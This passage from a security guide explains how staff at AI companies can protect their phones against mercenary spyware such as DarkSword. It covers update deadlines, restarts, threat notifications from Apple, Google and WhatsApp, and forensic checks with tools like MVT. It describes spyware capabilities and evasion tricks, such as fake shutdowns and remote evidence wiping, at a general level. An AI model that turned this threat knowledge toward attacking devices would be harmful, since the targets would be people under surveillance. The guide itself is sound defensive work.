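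Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* states that devices with updated software "were not at risk from these reported attacks". This fits Google's finding that the last two flaws were not zero-days, but earlier attacks may have gone unreported. In November 2025, one group's copy of DarkSword didn't recognise iOS 18.7, which was already two months old. Google Threat Intelligence Group therefore suspects that the developers wrote the version-recognition code months earlier. If they had the rest of the chain by then, it could have infected a fully updated iPhone at the time.

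Apple's release notes also gave little sign that the November update was urgent. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki point out that Apple added the two kernel flaws to the notes only in December, when it fixed Safari, and didn't mark them as used by attackers. A security team that waits for a report of attacks before asking staff to update may therefore ask too late.

### How DarkSword reached more attackers

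The first known attacks were fairly selective. Google saw DarkSword used against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. In Ukraine, the attackers planted it on the websites of a news agency and an appeals court, according to Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026). Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki found that the server sent exploits only to Ukrainian internet addresses.

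Then someone leaked the kit on the code-sharing site GitHub. In late March 2026, a hacking group linked to Russia's FSB intelligence service was sending it in emails that used the name of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as bait. SecurityWeek reports that the campaign targeted think tanks, universities, governments, and financial and legal organisations. An AI company's policy staff often correspond with people at these kinds of organisations, so they could easily receive a similar email.

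By the end of July, at least seven unrelated operators had the kit, according to Censys' *What Is DarkSword?*. Censys, which scans the internet for malicious servers, had linked 180 websites to it. Some could not infect visitors. Of the 100 DarkSword websites Censys examined in April, 49 had none of the known exploit files. On the rest, most of the modules that steal passwords and files were identical, so operators seem to be using the leaked code with few changes.

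In August 2026, iVerify found a new version of DarkSword, P7, on a bank employee's iPhone. Schwarzenbach (2026) reports in *Gefahr für iPhones* that P7 uses no new flaws and targets phones without the available updates installed. Jungco (2026) reports in *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data* that it can also accept remote commands. In September, a Ukrainian government report still listed DarkSword among the tools used against Ukrainian targets (Antoniuk, 2026, *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*).

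*Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes a DarkSword variant in an Instagram advertisement that started its attack as the user scrolled, without a tap. The attacker probably wanted cryptocurrency, so even staff in tier 3 need to update promptly.

### How quickly people update

Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki estimated in March 2026 that 14.2% of iPhone users, or about 221.5 million phones, still ran iOS 18.4 to 18.6.2. Apple had released iOS 18.7 in September 2025, so those phones were about six months behind. The estimate is rough because it combines market statistics on iOS versions with a separate count of iPhones. There seem to be no public figures for AI company staff, but a security team could ask volunteers which version they run.

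In late March, Apple sent warnings to the lock screens of phones with old software, including some with iOS 17.0, according to ThaiCERT's *Apple Issues Urgent Lock Screen Alerts* (2026). Attackers can imitate these warnings, so staff should look for the update in Settings instead of following a link.

Some people had deliberately stayed on iOS 18. Apple released iOS 18.7.7 on 24 March, according to its *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026). At first only the iPhone XS and XR could install it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Issues Rare iOS 18 Security Update to Protect Against DarkSword Exploit* (2026). Owners of newer models had to move to iOS 26 or wait until 1 April, when Apple opened the update to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Expands iOS 18 Security Updates Amid DarkSword Threat* describes the wider release as a departure from Apple's usual practice.

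Staff shouldn't count on Apple doing this again. They should use the newest major version their phone supports, because older versions may not get every fix. Google's list, for example, gives iOS 26.3 as the only fix for the pointer authentication flaw.

### Why a fix may arrive late

Apple sends a new version first to people who look for it in Settings, and automatic updates may take days or weeks to install it on other phones. Staff in tier 1 should therefore install important updates by hand.

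Apple can also send small fixes, called Background Security Improvements, between full updates. They cover parts such as Safari and its browser engine, which attackers often target first. Only recent versions of iOS support them, and the owner can turn off automatic installation, so the setting under Privacy & Security is worth checking.

On Android, a fix may pass through several companies. Google or a chip maker writes it, the phone's manufacturer adapts it to each model, and some mobile carriers test it before their customers get it. Once Google publishes a fix, attackers can study it and attack phones that don't have it yet. Pixels avoid much of this delay because Google makes both the phone and the software. Chrome and some parts of Android update without waiting for the manufacturer.

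Two phones may both run Android 17 while one lacks several months of fixes, so the version number can be misleading. The date of the latest security update, also shown in Settings, is a better check.

### Deadlines for each tier

A deadline for installing updates can reduce how long a phone has a publicly known serious flaw. Suppose Apple fixes one such flaw every 30 days. Someone who always waits 14 days to update has a phone with a known flaw 47% of the time (14/30), compared with 3% (1/30) for someone who always waits one day.

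The time available to update may also be shrinking. Recorded Future (2026) expects AI-assisted research to help attackers turn flaws into attacks faster and to make exploits cheaper for skilled attackers. Calif reports building phone attacks in hours with an unreleased OpenAI model, which is consistent with that forecast.

There seems to be no public standard for updating the personal phones of AI company staff. These deadlines are a judgement, counted from the day the fix becomes available for the phone:

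| Situation | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are known to be using the flaw | 24 hours | 3 days | 7 days |
| Any other security update | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| The phone no longer gets security updates | Replace it before support ends | Replace it within 30 days | Replace it within 90 days |

The second row has short deadlines because of what happened with the November 2025 update. When an update is urgent, the security team's message should give the version number staff will see in Settings once it is installed, and offer help to anyone whose phone is too full to install it. Anyone who has just received a threat notification should speak to an examiner before updating or restarting, because either may destroy traces of an attack.

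### What a restart removes

Many implants run only in the phone's temporary memory, which a restart clears. An implant that survives restarts may need another exploit to get past the phone's signature checks, and it leaves stored files that an examiner might find.

DarkSword's developers avoided this work. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki found that the implants they examined run inside system processes that are already active and have no way to survive a restart. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that the developers wrote everything in JavaScript, so they didn't need to defeat the protections that stop unsigned programs from running.

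A restart would remove these implants, but usually too late, since Lookout estimates that DarkSword finishes stealing data within minutes. If the theft takes five minutes and the owner restarts the phone once a day at a time unrelated to the attack, the chance that the restart interrupts the theft is 5/1,440, or about 0.3%.

Restarts are more useful against an implant that stays on the phone to record conversations and read new messages. The attacker's access lasts at most the time between restarts, and half that on average, so a weekly restart leaves an average of 3.5 days of access and a daily one leaves 12 hours. These figures assume that the infection happens at a random time, that the implant can't survive a restart and that the attacker doesn't return.

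The benefit shrinks if the attacker can infect the phone again. If this takes a time *d* after each restart, the attacker has access for (*T* − *d*)/*T* of the time:

| Time needed to reinfect the phone | Access with a daily restart | Access with a weekly restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 99% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 96% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 93% |

An attacker with a zero-click exploit can reinfect the phone without the owner doing anything, until an update fixes the flaw. An attacker with a one-click exploit has to persuade the owner to open another link, and one who uses an infected website has to wait for the owner to visit it again.

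Reinfecting a phone after a restart also carries some risk for the attacker. When iVerify's researchers tested DarkSword from the attackers' own servers, repeated attempts often crashed the test phones. Crashes can expose an exploit, so frequent restarts may deter an attacker who wants to protect an expensive zero-day, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Daily restarts are worthwhile for tier 1 because they take only a minute or two. The best time is shortly before a confidential conversation. If an update is waiting, the employee should install it first, since this normally restarts the phone and may also stop an attacker from returning the same way.

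### Automatic restarts and fake shutdowns

The automatic restart after about three days without an unlock mainly hinders someone who has taken the phone. Once the owner has entered the passcode after startup, the phone keeps many of its encryption keys in memory, even while the screen is locked. A forensic tool that gets past the lock may be able to use those keys to read the data. A restart clears them, and most of the data stays unreadable until someone enters the passcode. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, restarts after 18 hours by default, which gives a thief or a border officer less time.

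Spyware can also fake a shutdown. In January 2022, the phone security company ZecOps demonstrated an iPhone that appeared to switch off and restart while malicious code kept running and could still use the camera and microphone. There seems to be no public case of mercenary spyware doing this, but it is plausible because implants often control the software that draws the screen. DarkSword, for instance, runs code inside SpringBoard, the process that displays the iPhone's home screen.

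A forced restart with the phone's buttons is harder to fake than the on-screen power control, but an implant could show the Apple logo early so that the owner lets go of the button before the phone restarts. For an important conversation, leaving the phone in another room is safer than assuming it is off because the screen is black.

### Removing ways in

Staff should delete messaging apps they no longer use. These are good apps to remove first, because many let anyone who knows the owner's phone number send data to the phone. Deleting an app removes the software that would process a malicious message, and closing the account as well stops people from sending messages that nobody will read.

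They should then restrict the apps they keep. WhatsApp can stop people outside the owner's contacts from adding the owner to groups, which might have kept Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone out of the group where he was sent a malicious PDF. Its Strict Account Settings also block attachments from unknown senders. Neither setting helps if the attacker has taken over a contact's account.

Other filters only change what the owner sees. The iPhone can move texts from unknown senders to a separate list, but only after the phone has received and processed them. The filter makes the owner less likely to open a malicious link, but it doesn't reliably stop a zero-click exploit.

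The owner can also switch off iMessage and FaceTime. Switching off iMessage would remove a route that Pegasus customers have used more than once to attack phones. But the owner's conversations would then move to ordinary texts, which the mobile operator may be able to read. For most staff, Lockdown Mode is the better choice because it blocks most attachments and keeps iMessage's encryption. Switching iMessage off makes sense for someone whose contacts already use Signal.

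Link previews are harder to judge because apps create them in different ways. In some apps, the sender's phone fetches the page and sends a title and picture with the link. In others, a company server or the recipient's phone fetches the page. Turning previews off helps most when the recipient's phone does this, because it contacts the attacker's website automatically only in that case. Signal's setting controls previews for links the owner sends, so switching it off does little about incoming ones.

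Changing browsers does little to protect an iPhone, because nearly all iPhone browsers use the same engine as Safari and share many of its flaws. One group using DarkSword added code that reopened its page in Safari if the visitor was using Chrome. Google Threat Intelligence Group took this as a sign that the attackers had no working exploit for Chrome, but the redirect still put Chrome users at risk. On Android, browsers can use different engines, but a little-known browser that updates slowly may be less safe than Chrome.

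An ad blocker in the browser wouldn't have stopped the Instagram attack, because the advertisement appeared inside the app. Staff in tier 1 could delete social media apps and use those services on a laptop. Parker recommends keeping software updated and running detection on the phone itself. Updating has strong support, but detection is a product that iVerify sells.

Denying apps access to precise location can make an employee harder to find through advertising. Parker notes that advertisers can choose their audience by device, iOS version, location and interests. An app without this access has less location data to share with them, though the phone's internet address still gives a rough location.

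Each of these changes can backfire if it pushes people to a less secure channel. If a researcher deletes Signal to reduce the attack surface, colleagues may send the same information by text message or personal email, which are easier to intercept. Staff should agree on a replacement with the people they talk to before they close a channel. One encrypted app that updates automatically and limits contact from strangers is usually better than five that the owner rarely checks.

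## Responding to a spyware warning from Apple, Google or WhatsApp

Attackers can sometimes infect even a fully updated phone, and the owner may first hear of it from Apple, Google or WhatsApp. All three send threat notifications to users whom sophisticated attackers have probably targeted. A notification is good evidence of an attempted attack, but it doesn't show whether the attack succeeded, so the employee and the employer have to act before they know.

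### What each company's warning means

Apple calls its notifications high-confidence alerts that mercenary spyware has targeted the recipient individually, although it says its investigations can never be completely certain. It does not name the attacker or reveal what it detected, because that could help attackers avoid detection. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Sends Fresh Wave of Spyware Notifications to French Users* (2025), the French incident response team CERT-FR takes a notification to mean that someone targeted at least one device linked to the recipient's account. An employee with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac should therefore suspect all three.

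Google's warnings are about accounts and cover a much wider range of attacks. Google (2017) says it sends one when a government-backed attacker has probably tried to get into someone's account or computer, for example by phishing. Help Net Security's *New alerts for Gmail users targeted by state-sponsored attackers* reports that fewer than 0.1% of users ever receive one. For a service with a billion users, that could still mean up to a million warnings, so a Google warning alone is much weaker evidence of mercenary spyware than one from Apple. Google recommends a security key, which helps against a stolen password but doesn't remove spyware from a phone.

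WhatsApp warns people when it believes attackers have tried to reach them through its app. *WhatsApp reveals nearly 100 journalists & civil society members were allegedly targeted* (Kirchgaessner and Bodnar, 2025) reports that in January 2025 WhatsApp had "high confidence" that the people it was warning had been targeted and "possibly compromised". Unlike Apple, WhatsApp publicly named the spyware vendor, Paragon.

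None of the companies says exactly what triggers a warning. A company might discover an account that attackers use to send exploits, then look up everyone that account had contacted. This would explain why warnings often arrive in waves, months after the attack. Another reason for the waves, according to Google, is that it often warns people in batches rather than in real time, to keep its detection methods secret.

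A phone can be infected even if its owner has received no warning. Pegasus infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a former member of the European Parliament, about five months before Apple first warned him, and companies can't warn people about attacks they don't detect.

### Telling a real warning from a fake

A fake spyware warning makes an effective phishing message because it frightens people and gives them a reason to act quickly. In its genuine notifications, Apple never asks the recipient to open a link or file, install an app or profile, or give a password or verification code by email or phone.

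Apple now shows the alert on the iPhone's lock screen and in Settings, and sends an email. The lock-screen version begins "Apple detected a mercenary spyware attack targeted at your iPhone", according to Gizmodo. Attackers can copy this wording and forge an email's sender. The employee can reliably check an alert by signing in to the Apple Account page, where a genuine notification appears at the top. They should type the page's address on a different device, because spyware could change what the phone displays.

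If the banner is missing, the message is probably fake, but the employee should still report it because someone may be trying to steal their login. Staff may also confuse spyware warnings with Apple's lock-screen reminders to update old software, which don't mean that anyone has targeted them individually.

When Google warns an employee about a work account, it also alerts the organisation's administrator, according to its *Government-backed attack alerts*, so the employer can check the warning separately. Google says the alert may be a false alarm. WhatsApp doesn't seem to have an equivalent of Apple's account page, so an employee who gets a warning in WhatsApp should not reply or follow its links until the security team or an outside specialist has checked it.

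### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

WhatsApp's January 2025 warnings went to around 90 people in more than two dozen countries. Tech Monitor reports that WhatsApp referred them to Citizen Lab for help with their phones. Seven were in Italy, whose government denied any involvement, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025). ANSSI notes that by June an Italian parliamentary report had established that the country's intelligence agencies used Paragon's Graphite against two members of a migrant rescue organisation. A warning can therefore lead to an investigation that identifies the spyware customer, even if the warning itself does not.

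A zero-click attack reported in August 2025 combined a flaw in WhatsApp with one in Apple's software. WhatsApp told The Hacker News (2025) that it had warned fewer than 200 users who might have been targets.

Apple sent at least five waves of notifications in 2025. CERT-FR recorded four between March and September and announced another on 2 December, but its list covers only the waves it knows about.

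The next large wave of Apple warnings, on 13 August 2026, reached people in 110 countries, according to Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). John Scott-Railton, a Citizen Lab researcher, called the number and geographic spread of public posts about it "pretty unprecedented". Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that requests for help rose sharply at iVerify and at Access Now, a digital rights group that runs a security helpline. One recipient, a Ukrainian soldier, knew of others in the military who had received the same warning.

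It is unclear how many more people Apple warned than in earlier waves, because Apple doesn't seem to have published the number of recipients. Earlier waves reached 92 countries in April 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns Users in 92 Countries About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2024), and 100 in April 2025, according to The Record's *Apple notifies victims in 100 countries of likely spyware targeting*, but these totals don't measure how many people Apple warned. Apple also made its notifications more visible in August, so some of the extra requests may have come from people who would previously have missed the email.

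Apple sent another wave of warnings in late October, to people in 99 countries. Smalley reported that figure from a screenshot of the notification that the security researcher Costin Raiu posted, and *Apple Sent Out iPhone Spyware Alerts In 99 Countries* (deCourville, 2026) gives the same number. *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (TechSpot, 2026) repeats the August figure but also reports Raiu's view that the two rounds were unrelated. In early November, Raiu said the logs he had seen did not yet show signs of compromise that could identify the attacker.

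### How recipients respond

No interview or survey study seems to have measured what people do after a spyware warning, or whether it helps them. The closest research is on ordinary notifications about new logins. *Understanding Users’ Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) describes an experiment with 229 people who thought they were taking part in a psychological test. Some received a notification about their own login, and others about one they hadn't made. Participants generally recognised their own logins but needed more help to stop the malicious ones. A spyware warning is harder to judge because the recipient has no memory of a login to compare it with.

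People can miss a warning, as Kouloglou did, or lose the evidence after reading one, as happened when someone reset Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone's phone. Google introduced a full-page warning and Apple moved its alerts to the lock screen, which suggests both companies thought people were overlooking the earlier versions. No figures seem to exist on how many recipients dismiss a genuine warning as a scam.

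Journalists who receive these warnings often go public. Francesco Cancellato, the first journalist to disclose one of WhatsApp's Paragon warnings, said he felt "violated". Ragıp Soylu, a reporter in Turkey, called his third Apple warning of 2026 a "badge of honour". Radwan Mortada, a Lebanese filmmaker, worried most about his sources. An AI researcher has less to gain from publicity and may fear for their job, so public cases are a poor guide to what AI company staff would do.

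These cases also don't show how often a warning means an infection. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) says that forensic checks have confirmed infections in many cases, including in India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. But it doesn't give the number of phones checked, and people who seek a check may differ from those who don't. A security team should plan for a real infection without telling the employee that the warning proves one.

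### Preserving evidence or cutting off the attacker

Advice conflicts on what to do with the phone. Access Now tells recipients to make sure the phone is up to date, turn on Lockdown Mode and back it up, but not to erase it. In September 2025, CERT-FR advised people not to alter the device in any way, even by restarting it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France Warns Apple Users of New Spyware Campaign* (2025). Recipients can't follow both, because updating iOS normally restarts the phone, and so does turning on Lockdown Mode.

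Restarting or updating the phone may shut the attacker out, but it can also destroy evidence an examiner needs to work out what happened. Doing nothing can destroy evidence too, because a phone that stays on keeps overwriting old data, as Access Now points out in a separate guide.

A spare phone resolves most of this conflict. The employee can stop using the suspect phone and leave it switched on and charging in a room where nobody talks, while the company uses another device to cancel the phone's access to work accounts. The attacker may still be able to copy what is on the phone, but will learn little new. If the spyware has been there for 90 days, one more day adds only about 1% to the time it has had to copy old files.

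ANSSI warns that spyware can keep recording in airplane mode and send the recordings when the connection returns. Disconnecting the phone might stop the operator from ordering the implant to delete itself, but it also changes the device, so the employee should ask the examiner first. The examination needs to start soon, because an iPhone restarts automatically after about three days without being unlocked, which could destroy evidence. If the examination can't begin by then, the owner should unlock the phone once a day.

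It is reasonable to give the specialist 24 hours, though that limit is a judgement. If nobody can examine the phone by then, the employee should back it up to a computer, then install updates, restart it and turn on the hardened mode. An employee who has to keep using the phone because they have no other should back it up and update it immediately, although a backup preserves less evidence than the phone itself.

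The company shouldn't delay cancelling logins in the hope of keeping the attacker unaware. The warning appears on the phone's screen, so an attacker who controls the phone may already have seen it.

### The first hour, day and week

| When | Employee | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Check the warning on another device, photograph it and keep the email. Stop using the phone but leave it on. Call the security team from a different phone. | Confirm who is calling. Provide a clean phone, end the suspect phone's work sessions and contact a forensic specialist. |
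| First day | Change important passwords from a clean device, starting with email. List every device on the same account. | Replace login credentials the phone held and check for unusual logins. Agree in writing what the specialist may examine. Ask whether colleagues have received warnings. |
| First week | Write down recent travel, sensitive conversations and odd messages. Warn close contacts. Update, erase or replace the phone once the specialist agrees. | Work out what information the phone could have exposed. Offer help to relatives and assistants. Move the employee to tier 1. |

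The security team has to confirm the caller's identity because an impostor could tell the same story to get a new login. A video call may not be enough now that AI can imitate faces and voices. The team could call a relative or colleague who is with the employee, using a number it already has, or ask the employee to come to the office.

Changing a password achieves little if the confirmation code goes to the suspect phone. The company should give the employee a new security key in person, remove the phone as a login method and separately end existing sessions, in case the attacker has copied a session cookie. It should also cancel and replace secrets such as VPN certificates, as ANSSI recommends for a lost or stolen work phone. ANSSI also recommends erasing a lost phone remotely, but the company should not do that here because it would destroy the evidence.

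In its 2025 report, ANSSI said it did not know of any attack on an office network that had begun with a compromised phone. Cancelling credentials is therefore a precaution, but it is a small burden relative to the risk when the employee can change the company's most valuable systems.

If the clean phone uses the old number or Apple Account, an attacker with a zero-click exploit may be able to reach it the same way. The security team should set it up as new, without restoring the old phone's backup. The team should also install all updates and turn on the hardened mode before the employee signs in, and keep the most sensitive work off the phone until the specialist has reported.

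Apple directs recipients of its warnings to Access Now's helpline, but the helpline assists only members of civil society, such as journalists and activists, so most AI company staff would not qualify. The company should therefore sign an agreement with a forensic specialist before anyone receives a warning, and check how quickly that specialist can start. Staff in France can also contact CERT-FR.

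The employee should speak to a lawyer before reporting the attack to any other authority, as Access Now recommends, because that authority could be part of the government behind the attack. The company's lawyer represents the company, so the employee may need their own, particularly if they are not a citizen of the country where they work.

The employee should also tell close contacts from the clean phone, starting with anyone who shared information that could endanger them or be valuable to an attacker. A short message can say that someone may have read their conversations since a certain date and ask them not to send anything sensitive to the old phone. The employee should also tell relatives that the phone's microphone may have picked up conversations at home, and ask them to check their own accounts for warnings.

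If several people on one team receive warnings in the same wave, the attacker is probably interested in their work, and the company should extend its checks to the whole team. According to ANSSI, repeated warnings to one person are typical of precise targeting. An employee who receives a warning should stay in tier 1 even if the examination finds nothing, because the examination can't rule out an infection.

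### Making it safe to report a private warning

Google can alert an employer to an attack on a work account, but the company usually learns of an attack on a private account only if the employee reports it. There seems to be no published research on how to encourage such reports, so a company can start with what employees are likely to fear, such as losing access to a project, having to hand over private messages or being blamed for opening a link.

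The company should answer these fears in writing before anyone receives a warning. It can promise not to discipline anyone for being a target, opening a malicious link or putting off an update. It can also offer to pay for a specialist, whom the employee chooses from two or three. The company can agree that the specialist will keep the employee's photographs and messages private and report only whether there are signs of an attack, when it happened and what work information it may have exposed.

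The company shouldn't promise employees that nothing will change if they report a warning, because the suspect phone has to lose access to work systems and, if it held customer data, the law may require the company to notify others. The company can promise that the employee will keep their own access, get a replacement phone the same day and stay on their project. If a manager later wants to move the employee to other work, someone outside that team should review the decision, or colleagues will conclude that it is safer not to report a warning.

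Staff should be able to report a warning to a named security team member outside their management chain, at any hour and from any phone. Former staff need the same contact, since Apple's warning to the exploit developer from Trenchant arrived after he had lost his job. The company could also run an announced drill and measure how long people take to call. A slow response would show a problem with the reporting process. A year without reports is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody received a warning or that nobody wanted to mention one.

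## Examining a phone for traces of spyware

A forensic examination can confirm that spyware infected a phone, but it can't prove that a phone is free of it. The examiner sees only part of the phone, the most detailed records may last only a few days, and spyware can delete its own traces. A company therefore has to decide in advance what to do if an examination finds nothing.

### What an examiner can see

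On most computers, an examiner can copy the whole disk and often the memory. But iOS and Android block even the phone's owner from reading system files and the memory of running programs. An examiner could use an exploit to get around this, but that would alter the phone and might damage the evidence. Most examinations therefore rely on data that the owner can export.

An iPhone owner can export a backup, which contains messages and app records, and a sysdiagnose, a diagnostic file that Apple designed for its support staff and developers and that contains mostly system logs. Neither would normally include a copy of an implant that runs only in memory, so the examiner looks for side effects, such as a malicious link in a message, an odd crash, or data use by an unrecognised program.

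### An MVT examination, step by step

The best-known free tool for this work is the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT), from Amnesty International. It searches data exported from a phone for indicators of compromise, which are domain names, process names and other traces that researchers have linked to a particular attack. MVT's *Introduction* describes it as a tool for technologists and investigators, not for people who want to check their own phones.

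To start the examination, the owner connects the iPhone to a computer and backs up its data, which may take up to 30 minutes, according to MVT's *Backup with iTunes app*. The backup should be encrypted because Apple leaves some useful records, including calls and Safari history, out of unencrypted backups. Encrypted backups also contain saved passwords, so the examiner has to guard the copy.

A diagnostic file is quicker to make. The owner presses both volume buttons and the power button together, and within a few minutes the phone produces a file of about 200 to 400 megabytes, according to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky. MVT mainly reads backups and full copies of the phone's files, so the examiner needs another tool to read most of the diagnostic file. An examiner who wants both should make the diagnostic file first, because its most detailed logs disappear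 first.

For Android phones, examiners use a companion program called AndroidQF. Amnesty International's *Detecting NoviSpy spyware with AndroidQF and the Mobile Verification Toolkit* (2024) tells them to choose "No backup" and to discard copies of trusted apps. This leaves most of the owner's private data on the phone.

Some spyware lets its operators destroy evidence before the examiner collects it. *Digital safety*, a guide from Reporters Without Borders, warns that ResidentBat's operators can erase a phone's data remotely, so the owner should switch on airplane mode before running MVT. The owner should still ask the examiner first.

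Next, MVT decrypts the backup and extracts the records into separate files, such as one for text messages and another for visited web pages. It then compares the records with lists of indicators, checking links in messages against known malicious domains and the names of programs that used data against known spyware processes.

These lists can be old. In an example from SocialTIC, a Mexican digital rights group, MVT loaded 1,549 Pegasus indicators during an examination in July 2025. They came from a file whose name is dated July 2021.

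New spyware can also operate for a long time before anyone publishes an indicator. *UltraMob*, published by the Italian group Osservatorio Nessuno on 30 November 2026, describes previously unknown Italian spyware for iPhones and Android phones. The first web addresses used in the campaign had appeared more than a year earlier. An examiner who relied on public indicators before the report came out would probably have found no match. MVT also flags iPhone apps from outside the App Store, but UltraMob would have passed that check because its iPhone version was in the App Store when the group discovered it.

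MVT's developers warn that public indicators are not enough to show that a phone is clean, and that reliable help also requires indicators that research groups keep private.

MVT then arranges the records into a timeline. Suppose a text message with a link arrives at 14:02, Safari opens an unfamiliar domain a few seconds later, the browser crashes at 14:03, and an unknown process starts sending data at 14:05. Each event could be harmless, but the sequence looks like a one-click attack.

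Finally, an expert has to interpret the results. A match may only mean that the owner received a malicious link and never opened it. Security staff at an AI company might also cause a match by visiting a malicious domain for research. If there is no match, the expert still has to look for programs or patterns that don't belong on the phone.

### The records that matter on an iPhone

The table draws partly on MVT's list of the records it extracts. The shutdown log is also in the diagnostic file.

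| Record | What it may reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crash logs | An exploit that failed or left a program unstable | Ordinary bugs cause crashes too, and spyware can delete the logs |
| Process and data use | An unknown program, and roughly when it ran | One important record covers mobile data but not Wi-Fi |
| Shutdown log | A process that was still running when the phone tried to shut down | Newer Pegasus and Predator versions don't leave the known traces |
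| Message attachments | Unusual files from a zero-click attack | The owner or the spyware may have deleted them |
| Links and browsing history | A visit to a known infection page | Useful mainly after researchers have identified the domain |
| System preferences | Whether Lockdown Mode was on | Not proof that it was on, or working, during the attack |

An iPhone's most detailed logs cover the shortest time. Vandeplas, Borreguero Rincón and Durvaux (2025), in *Building a pipeline to analyse iOS devices at scale*, found that system logs covered two to three days, though one set contained more than 11 million ordinary log messages. Crash logs went back much further but were easier for an attacker to tamper with.

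The forensic software company ElcomSoft reports even shorter periods. In *Extracting Apple Unified Logs*, it puts the useful part of a diagnostic file at roughly the last 24 hours, though copying the system logs with a computer instead can sometimes recover 10 to 30 days. In its *Extracting and Analyzing Apple sysdiagnose Logs*, a test phone's records of installed apps covered only 10 days, while its shutdown log went back to 2022.

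Apple's warnings often arrive months after an attack, so most of these detailed logs will be gone by then. Tier 1 staff could create a diagnostic file once a month and keep it on an encrypted drive at home. A year of files would take less than 5 gigabytes. They would give the files to an examiner only if there was a reason to look. The files could show what was normal for that phone before the suspected attack, though nobody seems to have tested how much this would help.

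### The gap in the shutdown log

When an iPhone shuts down, iOS signals every running process to stop, and the shutdown log records any that are slow to exit. Some older versions of Pegasus and Predator appeared in this log, so it became a useful record of infections from years earlier.

In September 2025, iOS 26 changed how the phone kept the log. iVerify's *Key IOCs for Pegasus and Predator Spyware Cleaned With iOS 26 Update* reported that each restart now overwrote the earlier entries instead of adding to them. Someone who installed iOS 26 and restarted the phone could therefore lose the only remaining evidence of an old infection. It is unclear whether Apple did this deliberately.

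Apple reversed the change in iOS 26.2, so iPhones keep the earlier entries again, according to *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log* (Frielingsdorf, 2026). Nobody seems to have reported another change since then. The update can't restore entries that a phone had already lost. Frielingsdorf says the known traces match only spyware versions from before 2023, so the missing entries mostly affect investigations of old attacks.

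Some people had put off installing iOS 26 to preserve their logs, which was risky because updates from late 2025 fixed flaws that DarkSword used. They could have preserved the logs by exporting a diagnostic file before updating.

### Why Android has kept less

Android phones have usually kept fewer records that help an examiner. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) explains that the most detailed system log has a fixed amount of space, so new messages soon overwrite old ones. Android also keeps only a limited number of crash records. If someone asks for help months after an attack, the log and crash records may contain nothing from when it happened.

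Intrusion logging, an optional part of Android's Advanced Protection, is designed to fill this gap. It records three kinds of events:

- **Security events**, such as an app being installed or removed, a program starting, or someone unlocking the phone.
- **Domain lookups**, with the name of the app that made each one.
- **Network connections**, again with the app's name.

A log of domain lookups is especially useful after a one-click attack, because it contains the malicious domain even if the infection page redirects the owner to a genuine website. If researchers identify that domain six months later, an examiner can search the log for it.

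By default, the phone uploads the encrypted logs once a day, and Google can't read them. An implant that controls the kernel might be able to alter or block entries before the next upload, but no one seems to have tested this publicly.

MVT's *Check Android Intrusion Logs* describes how the tool searches these logs for indicators and adds them to the timeline. The logs have to be switched on before the attack. At first the feature worked only on Pixels with Android 16 or later. The logs show which websites the owner visits, so they are much more sensitive than the records examiners used to collect from Android phones.

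### Who can examine an AI company employee's phone

Like Access Now's helpline, the other research groups with the most experience mainly help civil society. They also have private indicators and share what they learn. Amnesty International's *Digital Forensic Support* describes a partnership with six other organisations, including Access Now, to exchange information about threats.

| Option | Whom it serves | Main advantage | Main limit |
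|---|---|---|---|
| MVT | Anyone with the skills and the owner's consent | Free, and open to inspection | Public indicators miss new spyware |
| iVerify | Organisations and individuals | Can check many phones repeatedly | Outsiders can't fully check its methods |
| Amnesty International | Civil society | Experienced examiners with private indicators | Screens every request and has limited capacity |
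| Citizen Lab | Civil society, including academics | Experience with previously unknown attacks | Accepts cases that fit its research |
| Access Now | Civil society | Runs a 24-hour helpline | Screening and analysis can take time |

Most AI company staff therefore can't rely on the last three options. Amnesty International's *Support against digital attacks* (2024) states that its team can't respond to requests from outside civil society. In April 2025, Amnesty also stopped accepting forensic requests from the public because it lacked capacity. A researcher who also works at a university might qualify for help from Citizen Lab, but the company shouldn't plan on it.

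Commercial scanners are easier to get. An app on the phone can collect data regularly, so the vendor may notice a trace before it disappears. The vendor can also add private indicators quickly. iVerify's *First Known Mass iOS Attack* reports that the company added indicators for the Coruna exploit kit to its business product and its app for individuals.

An iPhone app can't search the system freely, and experts can disagree about what a rare crash means, as Apple and iVerify did over NICKNAME. Frielingsdorf, who works for iVerify, argues that Apple should give security companies better access to the iPhone, as it already does on the Mac. iVerify would benefit, but so would its competitors, and outsiders might then be able to compare several products.

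A large employer can also build its own system. Vandeplas and colleagues describe one at the European Commission, which manages more than 10,000 iPhones and iPads, some of them owned by staff. Apple offers no way to collect diagnostic files remotely through MDM, so the Commission built an app that shows employees how to make one and send it in. It also designed a touchscreen kiosk for staff who need help in person.

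The Commission's security team chose diagnostic files over MVT backups partly because the diagnostic files contain much less private data. It has released its analysis software for others to use. The team wants Apple's threat notifications to give a clearer date, to help examiners find the relevant part of the logs. Its presentation gave no figures for infections found or missed.

An AI company with a few thousand staff probably doesn't need to build as much. It could use a commercial scanner for volunteers in tiers 1 and 2, and send any suspicious result to the specialist it has hired to handle warnings. It should ask the scanner's vendor and the specialist how they handle false alarms and whether they have indicators beyond the public lists.

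### What a positive or clean result means

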